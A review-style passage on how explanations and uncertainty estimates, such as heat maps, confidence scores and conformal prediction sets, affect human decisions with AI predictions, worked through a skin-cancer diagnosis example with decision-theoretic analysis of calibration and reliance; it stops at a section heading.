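# Explanations and uncertainty estimates as aids to human use of AI predictions

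## Explanations and uncertainty estimates: what a user is shown and what is measured

Designers add explanations and uncertainty estimates to an AI system's predictions to help people use those predictions well. An explanation is information about why a model gave a prediction, such as which inputs mattered. An uncertainty estimate is information about how likely the prediction is to be wrong, or about which other outcomes remain plausible. Showing this estimate to users is called uncertainty communication. Both aids matter most in fields where a person makes the final decision, such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed over 100 papers on such decisions and grouped both aids with the prediction itself and figures on the model's overall performance as "AI assistance elements".

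Suppose a doctor has a photograph of a dark spot on a patient's back, and a model trained on such photographs labels it "benign". She can accept the label and send the patient home, or doubt it and take a biopsy. Most of the lesions that the model labels benign are harmless moles, but a few are melanomas, which cause most skin-cancer deaths, and she can't tell the two apart from the label alone.

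### What an explanation adds to the label

She will most likely be shown an explanation in the form of an image. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. The most common technique, used in seven papers, was Grad-CAM, which colours the photograph according to how much each region contributed to the prediction. This produces a heat map, also called a saliency map. Heat maps are a form of feature attribution, a type of explanation that scores how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. For a model that uses a patient's records instead of a photograph, feature attribution produces a bar chart, which might show age raising the predicted risk and a clean family history lowering it.

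A heat map shows where in an image the evidence for a prediction is, but not what the evidence is. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues call this the interpretability gap in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024). If the map highlights the lower left of a lesion and the doctor finds a telling feature there, she will assume that the model used that feature, and she may be wrong. The same area could contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, which neural networks have learned to associate with cancer. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Su-In Lee, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, describes a further difficulty specific to skin, where the attributes that matter are textures and tones that overlap in one place, so highlighting that place does not separate them.

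An example-based explanation would instead show the doctor similar past lesions with their confirmed diagnoses. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reports a reader study of a tool that combines this kind of retrieval with saliency maps. Similar cases can also convey some uncertainty. If three of ten similar lesions turned out to be melanomas, the doctor has both a reason for the prediction and a rough measure of doubt.

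A counterfactual explanation is a copy of the input, altered so that the model's prediction changes. The doctor would see her patient's lesion next to a synthetic copy with darker and more irregular pigment, which the model labels malignant. She could conclude that pigment affected the prediction. Researchers at Washington and Stanford used thousands of these image pairs to audit five skin-lesion classifiers, including two smartphone apps, and asked dermatologists to name what differed within each pair. According to the Allen School account, all five models relied partly on features that dermatologists consider relevant, but one or more also responded to hair or to the pinkness of the surrounding skin, which may be due only to lighting.

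The last type, written reasons, puts the explanation in the doctor's vocabulary. The system that Chanda and colleagues built checks for each item on a list of diagnostic signs, infers melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma signs, then prints the signs and outlines where it found them. For a harmless mole, the text might read "only one pattern and only one colour". This system bases its prediction on the signs it names. Most explanations in the field are post hoc, meaning that a separate algorithm reconstructs them after the prediction, so they can misdescribe the model. One check is to scramble the pixels that a heat map marks as important and measure how much the model's output changes. If it hardly changes, the map marked the wrong pixels.

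### What an uncertainty estimate adds

Unlike any of these displays, the simplest uncertainty estimate gives a figure for how often the model is wrong about lesions like this one. It is a confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to the outcome it predicts, as in "benign, 90 per cent".

A prediction set replaces the single answer with a list, such as "mole, seborrhoeic keratosis, melanoma" (the middle item is a wart-like, harmless growth). A longer list signals more uncertainty. Conformal prediction, the usual method, uses a batch of cases with known answers to adjust the lists until they contain the true answer at a chosen average rate, say 90 per cent. The rate for a single condition can differ from that average. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, built such sets for seven skin conditions and met the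 overall target, but the sets contained the true answer more often than the target rate for ordinary moles and less often for melanomas. When they merged the seven conditions into benign and malignant, most sets contained both, which doesn't help a clinician decide between them. The chosen rate and the model both affect how long the lists get. With another model and a lower target of 80 per cent, *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025) reports one or two labels for most lesions in a large public image collection.

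A verbal hedge such as "probably benign" is even less precise, and people differ widely in what they take such words to mean. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of the phrase "very likely" in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel reserves the phrase for probabilities above 90 per cent, but readers took it to mean about 60 per cent. Some people also have trouble with numerical probabilities. In a 2010 survey in Germany and the United States, a fifth of respondents could not say which of 1, 5 and 10 per cent was the biggest risk.

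An interval is the natural way to show the uncertainty in a forecast of a quantity. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 943 crimes in a city, plus or minus 10, as a 95 per cent interval. If the method is sound, about 95 in 100 such intervals will contain the true count. A narrower interval means a more certain forecast.

Each of these displays is only as useful as its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The table below uses invented numbers for two models that state the same probabilities.

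| Stated chance of melanoma | Lesions with that figure | Melanomas among them, well-calibrated model | Melanomas among them, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 38 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 36 |

The doctor's lesion, at 90 per cent benign, is in the top row. With the overconfident model, that group contains twice as many melanomas as the display implies, and she cannot see this from one case. Even a well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. If one lesion in ten at a clinic is malignant, a model that gives every patient a 10 per cent chance of melanoma is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between patients.

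A probability also combines two kinds of uncertainty that call for different responses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when a spot is on the sole of the foot and the model was trained on few lesions there. More training examples would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world. Some early melanomas, for example, look just like moles in a photograph, and more photographs of the same sort would not help tell them apart, though a biopsy would. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) uses the term "predictive uncertainty" for the two combined. Most machine-learning models express only aleatoric uncertainty, as Bhatt and colleagues point out, so a confidence score can stay high on the kind of lesion that the training data lacked.

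### Where the two programmes came from

Work on explanations began with expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules written down by specialists. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections, could answer a doctor's "why?" by printing the rule it was applying. A deep neural network has no such rule to print. As these networks spread, people worried that they scored well by relying on irrelevant details, and the rulers in the skin photographs are a standard example. Developers also felt legal pressure to provide explanations. Chanda and colleagues read the European Union's data protection regulation as requiring that end users be able to interpret all algorithmic decisions, though this is a strong reading of a disputed text. In criminal justice, the push came from journalism. Lai and colleagues trace much of the interest in predicting reoffending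 to an article by ProPublica, a news organisation, on bias in the algorithms that American courts used.

Work on communicating uncertainty began earlier and in more fields. Meteorologists have long forecast the probability of rain and checked their forecasts against the weather. The Brier score, still a common measure of probability forecasts, comes from a 1950 paper in a meteorological journal. Researchers studying how people work with autopilots and control systems asked when an operator should trust the machine. John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that trust should match what the machine can do, and should differ between the situations it handles well and those it handles badly.

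Researchers in risk communication, the study of how to tell the public about dangers and uncertain facts, have also tested ways of stating uncertainty. The Winton Centre's *Communicating uncertainty* describes experiments in which large numbers of British participants read a claim, such as the number of tigers in India, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Giving a numerical range barely reduced trust, but a vague statement that there might be some uncertainty could lower it. Participants judged the credibility of published statistics and had no model's advice to accept or reject, so the experiments don't show whether a range improves decisions.

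Bhatt and colleagues tried to join the two programmes in a 2021 review for a conference on AI, ethics and society. They argued that research on algorithmic transparency had focused almost entirely on explainability. Yet a person can understand why a model produced an output and still be unable to judge whether the output is wrong, or whether the model has enough information to attempt the task. The skin case supports their argument, because a heat map centred on the lesion looks equally sensible whether the label "benign" is correct or fatally wrong. They concluded that uncertainty is itself a form of transparency that complements explanation, and that it can help developers find patient groups under-represented in the training data, show decision-makers which outputs deserve a second look, and help users trust the system in proportion to its merits.

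The argument's authors acknowledge that it depends on how the estimates are made and shown, because an uncalibrated estimate is false information and a badly chosen display can do harm even when the numbers are right. They imagine a model that gives wide intervals for the stage of a patient's breast cancer. Many healthy patients fall inside the range for early disease, and the doctors, who mistake the wide intervals for incompetence, always override the model. They wrote that research on how uncertainty estimates affect people's decisions with machine-learning models had only just begun, so their case rested mostly on principle and needed experiments.

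### The standard experiment and its measures

Most of those experiments, on both explanations and uncertainty, use the judge-advisor system, a design from the psychology of advice. A participant judges a case on her own, then sees the AI's answer and gives a final judgement. Some participants see only the answer, a condition called AI-only support in experiments on explanations. Others also see the explanation or uncertainty estimate being tested. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates the surge of such studies to around 2020 and notes that they typically used models that predict one label, so a participant could only accept or reject the advice.

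Asking people for an answer before and after they see the AI's output suits diagnosis well. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* describes a German study by Maron and others in which 12 dermatologists each classified 100 images as melanomas or moles. They then saw the same images with their earlier answers and the AI's output, and could revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this two-step procedure in 20. Comparing the two answers shows whether the advice changed anything. But the procedure also forces people to think before they see the advice, which a busy clinic does not. Of the 22 studies, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers, so most of the measurements come from participants with no professional stake in the answer.

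Accuracy, the share of final judgements that are correct, is the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22. Augmentation means that the human with AI is more accurate than the human alone. Complementary performance, also called human-AI synergy, is a much higher bar, because the human with AI must also be more accurate than the AI alone.

Other measures track behaviour. Agreement is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch rate is the share of cases in which a participant abandoned her first answer for the AI's. Agreement has an obvious flaw: a doctor who thought "benign" before she saw the model's "benign" agrees with it and may have ignored it completely. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance only over cases of disagreement:

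reliance = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ human's answer)

Even this leaves out whether the AI was right. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is the absence of both. Researchers count these differently. Suppose the doctor and the model both start from the same wrong diagnosis and she keeps it. Under the older convention that Raees and Papangelis describe, this is overreliance because her final answer matches the bad advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases because one cannot infer reliance when the two agreed from the start. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also includes only cases of initial disagreement. The stricter count is better evidence of the advice's influence, but the difference in counting makes overreliance rates hard to compare between papers.

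A related measure, trust calibration, is the extent to which people rely on the AI more when it is more likely to be right. Researchers also use questionnaires to measure self-reported trust, confidence and mental effort, and they can record the time per decision. Time matters because an aid that doubles reading time has a drawback even if accuracy rises.

An aid can look successful on one of these measures and not on another. For example, we can compare AI-only support with two imaginary aids on 100 lesions, where the model is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

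| | AI-only support | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right (of 80) | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong (of 20) | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Agreement with the AI | 72% | 88% | 76% |
| Underreliance | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Final accuracy | 76% | 76% | 88% |

Aid A raises agreement the most but does not make the doctor more accurate, because she accepts eight more correct labels and eight more wrong ones. Aid B barely changes agreement but raises her accuracy by 12 points, because it helps her tell correct labels from wrong ones. She beats the model's own accuracy of 80 per cent only with aid B.

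Real results can partly resemble those of aid A. In an experiment that Chanda and colleagues published in January 2024, 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions unaided, then with the AI's label, then with the label plus written reasons and outlined regions. Balanced accuracy, which weights melanomas and moles equally, rose from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent with the plain label. With explanations it was 73.2 per cent, a further rise small enough to be due to chance. Agreement with the AI rose by a statistically significant 2.4 points, and self-reported trust rose by about 17 per cent. The last phase also displayed the model's certainty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations. The clinicians trusted uncertain predictions as much as confident ones. A 2025 follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations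 significantly increased balanced accuracy, by 2.8 points over plain AI. Together with the 0.9-point rise in the earlier study, this suggests that explanations bring a small benefit that is hard to detect and much smaller than the gain from the label itself.

Uncertainty displays can fail in the same way. In a large experiment on decisions made with a language model, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens (the words and word fragments that the model generates) made people agree with the AI more often but no better at catching its errors.

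## Theory: what each kind of information is worth to a decision

Accuracy, the measure that most experiments use, is a poor guide to whether a doctor decided well. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give two reasons. First, a doctor can judge the odds correctly and still be wrong about the patient. If the features in a photograph usually mean melanoma, she is right to act on that, even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Second, errors differ in severity, since an unnecessary biopsy leaves a small scar while a missed melanoma can kill. Statistical decision theory handles both problems by judging a decision on its expected loss, given what the person knew when she made it.

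### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a biopsy does 1 unit of harm, a missed melanoma does 20, and a biopsy always finds the cancer in time. If the chance of melanoma is p, sending the patient home does 20p units of harm on average. The doctor should therefore take a biopsy when 20p exceeds 1, that is, when p exceeds 5 per cent. This threshold depends only on how much harm is assigned to a biopsy and to a missed melanoma. A clinic that put the harm of a missed melanoma at 50 would take biopsies above 2 per cent.

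Now suppose the model labels a lesion "benign" and gives it an 8 per cent chance of melanoma. The label is the most likely answer, but a doctor who follows it sends the patient home, with an expected loss of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6. A biopsy is the better choice because its loss is only 1, and a doctor who sees a calibrated 8 per cent takes one.

Hullman and colleagues generalise this comparison to define the value of any signal, where a signal is any information a display adds. Let L(a, S) be the loss from action a when the truth is S, and let V be the signal.

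cost without the signal = min over a of E[L(a, S)]

cost with the signal = E[min over a of E[L(a, S) | V]]

value of the signal = cost without the signal − cost with the signal

The signal lets the doctor pick the best action for each value it takes, instead of one action for every case. Suppose the model labels 1,000 lesions benign, of which 800 carry a 2 per cent risk and 200 carry 8 per cent. The average risk is 3.2 per cent, so if she sees only the label, she should send everyone home, with an expected loss of 0.64 per lesion. If she also sees the probabilities, she biopsies the 200 and the expected loss falls to 0.52. The probability is therefore worth 0.12 per lesion, all of it from the 200 cases where it changes what she does. If the two groups had carried risks of 2 and 4 per cent, even a perfectly calibrated probability would have been worth nothing to her, because she would still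 have sent everyone home.

A calibrated probability is also easy to use. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) restates a result from the 1990s: no rule based on the forecast alone gives a better average outcome than acting as if the forecast were true. The doctor needs to know how she values the possible outcomes, but nothing about the model. Two clinics that value those outcomes differently can use the same probability and each reach its own best decision.

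Poor calibration does harm only when the stated risk and the true risk fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If an overconfident model gives 10 per cent to lesions whose true risk is 20 per cent, the doctor takes a biopsy either way and loses nothing. If it gives 3 per cent to lesions whose true risk is 8 per cent, she skips the biopsy, and her expected loss is 1.6 instead of 1. The usual measure of miscalibration, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is therefore only a rough guide to the harm. Hullman and colleagues note that this gap limits the loss in any decision with limited stakes, but only loosely.

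A single probability leaves out information the doctor could use if she can postpone her decision. A 4 per cent risk could be based on thousands of similar lesions or on a dozen. The difference doesn't matter if she must choose today, but if she can order a second image first, she has more reason to do so when the estimate is based on a dozen. Hullman and colleagues point out that calibration does not convey this epistemic uncertainty, and cite a proof that no scoring rule can train a model to report it faithfully.

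### When an explanation adds to a probability

Suppose the model learned from a clinic that photographed harmless moles beside a ruler for routine monitoring, so a ruler in the photograph lowers its risk estimate. Of the lesions it puts at 8 per cent, a quarter have that low estimate because of a ruler, and their actual risk is 20 per cent. The other three quarters have an actual risk of 4 per cent. The average is still 8 per cent, so the model is calibrated, but the doctor can't use the probability to tell the two groups apart. A heat map can separate them if it correctly shows when the model relied on the ruler.

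| What the doctor uses | What she does with these lesions | Expected cost per lesion |
|---|---|---|
| The label "benign" | Sends everyone home | 1.60 |
| The calibrated 8 per cent | Takes a biopsy of every lesion | 1.00 |
| The 8 per cent and the heat map, without knowing what a ruler means | Takes a biopsy of every lesion | 1.00 |
| The 8 per cent and the heat map, knowing both risks | Takes a biopsy only in the ruler cases | 0.85 |
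| A perfect test | Takes a biopsy only of the melanomas | 0.08 |

The expected loss of 0.85 is an average over the quarter of lesions that the doctor biopsies, at 1 each, and the three quarters that she sends home, at 0.8 each (4 per cent of 20). The reduction of 0.15 comes entirely from the lesions without a ruler, since she was already taking biopsies of the others. To achieve it, she must know both that rulers mislead the model and that the risk for lesions without one is below 5 per cent. If that risk were 6 per cent, sending them home would bring an expected loss of 1.2 each, compared with 1 for a biopsy. She should also skip the heat map if studying it adds more than 15 per cent of the loss from a biopsy.

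In theory, more information can never make a rational person worse off, because she can ignore it. In practice, it can mislead a real doctor. If a neat heat map convinces her that the model is reliable and she goes back to following its label, her expected loss rises from 1 to 1.6.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* notes in a footnote that the heat map is worth nothing to a perfectly rational user. An explanation is a "garbling" of the photograph and the model's answer, meaning that it is derived from them, possibly with some loss. A user who has both, and who knows exactly how every possible photograph relates to disease, has no use for a summary of them. Hullman and colleagues make the same argument about prediction sets, and it applies equally to a probability that the model computed from the photograph. The argument therefore does not count against explanations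 in particular, since all these aids are for people who do not know the risk of disease for every photograph.

The aids differ in how much the user has to supply. To act on a calibrated probability, a doctor needs to judge how bad each kind of error would be. To act on a heat map, she also needs to know the risk that goes with each pattern it might show. If the clinic has measured those risks, it can display "20 per cent" or "4 per cent" instead of the heat map, which turns the explanation into a finer uncertainty estimate. An explanation offers more than such an estimate only when the doctor has relevant knowledge that the model lacks.

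### Explanations that let the user check the answer

Some explanations are useful even to a person who knows nothing about how the model usually behaves, because she can use them to check the answer itself. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In their maze example, the AI's answer is that a path leads to the exit. With no explanation, a person can only trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also highlights a path, she can trace it in seconds and solve only the mazes where the highlighted path runs through a wall. This can help her even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

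Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick. The check can be one-sided. For example, a highlighted path that runs through a maze wall is certainly wrong, but another path may still exist.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld listed 29 combinations of task and explanation from published experiments. In 24 of them the explanation, usually a feature attribution, did not let people verify the answer. Twenty-one of the 24 showed no complementary performance. The other three did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the result can't be attributed to the explanation. All five combinations with a verifiable explanation, including ones with mazes and trivia questions, showed complementary performance. These results fit the argument closely, but five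 is a small sample, and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results had been published.

In most decisions for which people build explainable AI, they cannot verify the AI's answer from its explanation, as they can with a maze. Highlighting a region of a photograph cannot prove that a mole is harmless, and listing a defendant's characteristics cannot prove that he will not reoffend. A doctor who wants to verify "benign" has to take a biopsy. Fok and Weld also consider it largely irrelevant whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. They are right about the maze, where a valid path is good evidence however the AI found it, but in the ruler example the heat map helps only if it correctly shows what the model relied on.

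The ruler example also shows that an aid can improve decisions without verifying anything. A probability of 8 per cent does not settle whether the lesion is a melanoma, but it saves 0.6 compared with following the label, and the heat map can save a further 0.15. Both help by sorting cases by risk. Fok and Weld's claim is only about complementary performance, and they accept that in the best case a feature attribution can expose a flaw in the model's reasoning and give the user grounds to reject its answer. Verification is therefore the most dependable way for an explanation to help, because the user needs only the ability to check.

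### How a conformal set is made and what it guarantees

Turning a prediction set into a decision is harder than it looks. Split conformal prediction, the usual form of conformal prediction, divides the cases with known answers into one batch for training the model and another for calibration. Suppose a clinic has confirmed diagnoses for 99 lesions that were not used in training, and it wants sets that contain the true diagnosis 90 per cent of the time.

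1. For each of the 99 lesions, compute a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n lesions and a permitted error rate α, this is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new lesion, compute one minus the model's probability for every possible diagnosis, and keep each diagnosis that scores at or below the threshold.

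If the threshold comes out at 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. The guarantee is

Pr(true diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

and the proof is short. If the new lesion comes from the same source as the 99, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 lowest. The argument does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A bad model still reaches 90 per cent, but with long and uninformative sets.

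The 90 per cent is an average over patients and over the batches of calibration lesions the clinic might have drawn. It is not the chance that this patient's set contains the true diagnosis, although Hullman and colleagues cite medical papers that describe it as a personalised measure. Among 1,000 lesions with 50 melanomas, a method could include the true diagnosis for 893 of the 950 harmless lesions but only 7 of the melanomas and still meet its target exactly. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder form of this imbalance in their skin data. No method can guarantee 90 per cent for each patient without assumptions about how the data arise. Designers can aim for 90 per cent within groups they name in advance, such as patients over 60, but this requires more calibration data. The guarantee also fails if the new lesions differ from the calibration batch, for instance because the clinic has changed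 its camera.

### Why the best use of a set is unclear

A model might give a lesion a probability of 0.62 of being a mole, 0.30 of being seborrhoeic keratosis and 0.08 of being melanoma. With a cut-off of 0.15, the prediction set contains mole and seborrhoeic keratosis but not melanoma. A biopsy is the better choice when the probability of melanoma is 8 per cent, so the set omits the number the doctor needs to make the decision.

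Hullman and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond this kind of case. A calibrated probability comes with a rule for using it, but a set does not indicate which of its members are more likely, so a doctor who wants the lowest average loss has no single best procedure. They describe several plausible procedures, which lead to different actions in the skin example.

| How the doctor reads "mole, seborrhoeic keratosis" | Chance of melanoma she infers | What she does |
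|---|---|---|
| Only the listed diagnoses are possible, and all are equally likely | 0% | Sends the patient home |
| The method misses the truth 10 per cent of the time, and melanoma is the only diagnosis left out | 10% | Takes a biopsy |
| Past records show how often this exact set left out a melanoma | Whatever the records show | Takes a biopsy if it is above 5% |
| She should prepare for the worst diagnosis on the list | She does not estimate one | Sends the patient home |

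Only the reading from past records is fully rational, and it does not directly use the 90 per cent guarantee. The doctor would also need to know how sets and diagnoses have corresponded in the past, which no display shows her. Hullman and colleagues do not conclude that designers should avoid sets. People may not use probabilities ideally either, and a set can save effort when there are hundreds of possible answers and nobody has time to consider them all. But the value of a set then depends on how people read it, which only trials can establish.

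Kiyani and colleagues had published one answer a month earlier, in February 2025, which Hullman and colleagues discuss. The answer is that sets suit people who want protection against bad outcomes more than a good average. Such a person chooses a risk tolerance α and wants the highest utility that she can count on with probability 1 − α, a quantity known in finance as value at risk. Kiyani and colleagues proved that if she knows only the set and its average coverage, and α is below one half, her best rule is to choose the action whose worst result over the diagnoses in the set is least bad. They also proved that, for any distribution of cases, the best policy by this standard is equivalent to applying the worst-case rule to a well-designed set, so using such a set need not lose any information that she needs.

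A cut-off on the model's probabilities does not generally produce the best sets. Kiyani and colleagues instead build sets from the consequences of each action. They find the action with the highest utility that the user can count on, then include every diagnosis under which that action gives at least that utility. For the lesion above and a tolerance of 5 per cent, the action is a biopsy, which has the same utility whatever the diagnosis, so the set lists all three diagnoses, including melanoma. In their experiments on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems, this method gave higher utility than earlier conformal methods at every tolerance they tried.

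The worst-case rule is less cautious than it sounds, because it covers only the worst case inside the set. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the doctor can send home a patient with an 8 per cent risk of melanoma, because the lesion is benign with probability 92 per cent. She would do the same if the loss from a missed melanoma were 200 instead of 20, because value at risk does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the tolerance are. And since the guarantee is an average over patients, if only one lesion in twenty is malignant, she could meet a 10 per cent tolerance by sending everybody home. A clinic that adopts this standard would have to set its tolerance well below the frequency of the disease. Expected loss directly includes the seriousness of the disease.

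Hullman and colleagues accept that risk aversion may be a reasonable assumption in diagnosis and treatment. But they doubt that decision-makers care most about coverage, and suggest that designers could set a minimum level of utility and then maximise coverage.

### When the doctor knows something the model does not

So far the doctor has had no information about the patient that the model lacks. If that were always so, there would be little reason to leave the decision with her, since decades of comparisons have found that statistical models on average outperform people working from the same information. But in a real clinic she can feel the lesion and ask whether it has changed. Given everything she knows, a probability calibrated on photographs may be wrong for her patient.

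*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) showed that this can keep even a sensible user of a perfectly calibrated model from deciding well. It assumes that a rational doctor becomes more willing to act as either the model's probability or her own suspicion rises. The invented figures below, for 800 lesions, show how decisions made this way can go wrong.

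| | Model gives 4 per cent | Model gives 8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's suspicion is low | 3 melanomas in 300 (1%) | 15 melanomas in 100 (15%) |
| Doctor's suspicion is high | 21 melanomas in 300 (7%) | 1 melanoma in 100 (1%) |

The model is calibrated, since 24 of the 600 lesions it puts at 4 per cent are melanomas, as are 16 of the 200 it puts at 8 per cent. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, because melanomas are more common where it is high. But when the model gives 8 per cent and the doctor is also suspicious, the cause is usually a scab on a scratched mole, which looks bad but is harmless. When the model gives 8 per cent and she is not suspicious, it has usually detected a faint pattern that she missed.

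The best policy is to take a biopsy when either the doctor is suspicious or the model gives 8 per cent, but not both, for a loss of 0.60 per lesion. No doctor would guess this, because if she takes a biopsy when she is suspicious and the model gives 4 per cent, she will surely also take one when it gives 8 per cent. The loss is then 0.70. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that infinitely many such situations exist. Some arise even when the model's probability is exactly right given the features available to it, so a more accurate model of the same photographs would not remove the problem.

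They propose a further requirement, which they call human alignment (unrelated to the values or goals of AI systems). Alignment holds if the outcome never becomes less likely when the model's confidence and the user's confidence both stay the same or rise. Under perfect alignment, some policy of the sensible kind is optimal, and under imperfect alignment the loss is at most proportional to the size of the violation. One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, or calibrating the model separately within each level of the user's confidence. In the example, a doctor with low suspicion would then see 1 or 15 per cent, and a doctor with high suspicion would see 7 or 1 per cent. Each could reach the optimum by applying the 5 per cent threshold. The drawback is that the doctor has to give her opinion before she sees the model's confidence, and calibration requires past cases in which doctors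 recorded theirs.

The evidence in the 2023 paper was suggestive. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed about 15,000 judgements by 471 people on four tasks, such as recognising a city from a photograph or guessing whether someone earned over $50,000. People who saw the AI's confidence beat the AI alone only on the city task, which was also the best-aligned. But the tasks also differed in many other ways, so the researchers called for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

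Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ran that experiment themselves in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), recruiting 703 people for an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated by design. Three groups of about 100 people played with the same AI, but the game biased which cards they saw to vary how closely each group's own impressions aligned with the AI's probabilities.

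When a participant's first guess was the worse bet, people in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the least-aligned group. Calibration could not explain this, because the AI's measured calibration error was lowest in the least-aligned group. A fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the least-aligned group, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities by multicalibration. The adjustment reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but the share of better guesses rose by only about 2 percentage points.

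The fourth group is the best guide for a designer, because the large effect came from changing what the participants knew, which nobody can do in a clinic, while the small one came from changing what the AI displayed. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from more calibration data or finer adjustments, but they have not shown one.

Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience how to use a model. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how much a learner loses while finding the best policy, with and without alignment. If she has 4 levels of confidence and the model has 100, then without alignment she has to learn the right action for each of 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, the best policy is a cut-off on the model's confidence for each level of her own, so she has to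 learn only 4 numbers. Without alignment, her worst-case loss over T decisions grows at least as fast as √(|H| × |B| × T) whatever algorithm she uses, where |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and model confidence levels. Under alignment, a simple algorithm keeps the loss to the order of √(|H| × T × log T), which does not depend on the number of model levels.

These results assume that the learner finds out the truth after every decision, whatever she decided. A stock trader does, because she can watch the price of shares she did not buy. A doctor who sends a patient home may never find out that the patient had melanoma, so she gets the least feedback on her most harmful errors.

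### Separating too much reliance from misplaced reliance

The same approach can show where a real user's decisions go wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* starts from a contradiction in the experiments. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, which is overreliance by the usual definition.

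The 2024 paper resolves this by comparing the user with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the user's answer and the AI's. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 lesions. Fifty of the photographs are sharp, and the model is right on 90 per cent of these. The other 50 are blurred, and the model is right on only 30 per cent of these and the doctor on the rest. Always following the model gives 60 correct answers. A rational decision-maker follows the model on the sharp photographs and the doctor on the blurred ones, and gets 80. Combining the two can therefore add at most 20 correct answers.

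The doctor follows the model on 40 of the sharp photographs and 30 of the blurred ones, and gets 60 right, no better than if she had always followed the model. She follows it in 70 cases, when the ideal is 50. The best anyone could do while following it 70 times is 72, by accepting its answer on all the sharp photographs and 20 of the blurred ones. Her shortfall of 20 therefore has two parts:

reliance loss = (80 − 72) / 20 = 40 per cent

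discrimination loss = (72 − 60) / 20 = 60 per cent

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. A general warning to trust the model less could reduce the number of cases in which she follows it to 50, but she might still choose the wrong ones. To recover the remaining loss, she needs something that separates the sharp photographs from the blurred ones, such as a confidence score that is lower for blurred images or an explanation that exposes the model's weakness on them.

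This method also takes into account how much each error matters. If the doctor and the model are equally good on some group of cases, it makes no difference whether she follows the model or her own judgment, yet a raw overreliance rate would still count mistakes that no strategy could have avoided. When Guo and her co-authors applied the method to three well-known experiments on AI advice, they found specific sources of loss in each that the original interpretations had missed.

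## Experiments that add an explanation to a prediction

In theory, an explanation helps users who can use it to check the answer, or who know which patterns in explanations accompany errors. To test whether people benefit in practice, researchers compare how they perform with an explained prediction and with the prediction alone. Most participants have been crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

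### A gain that came from agreement

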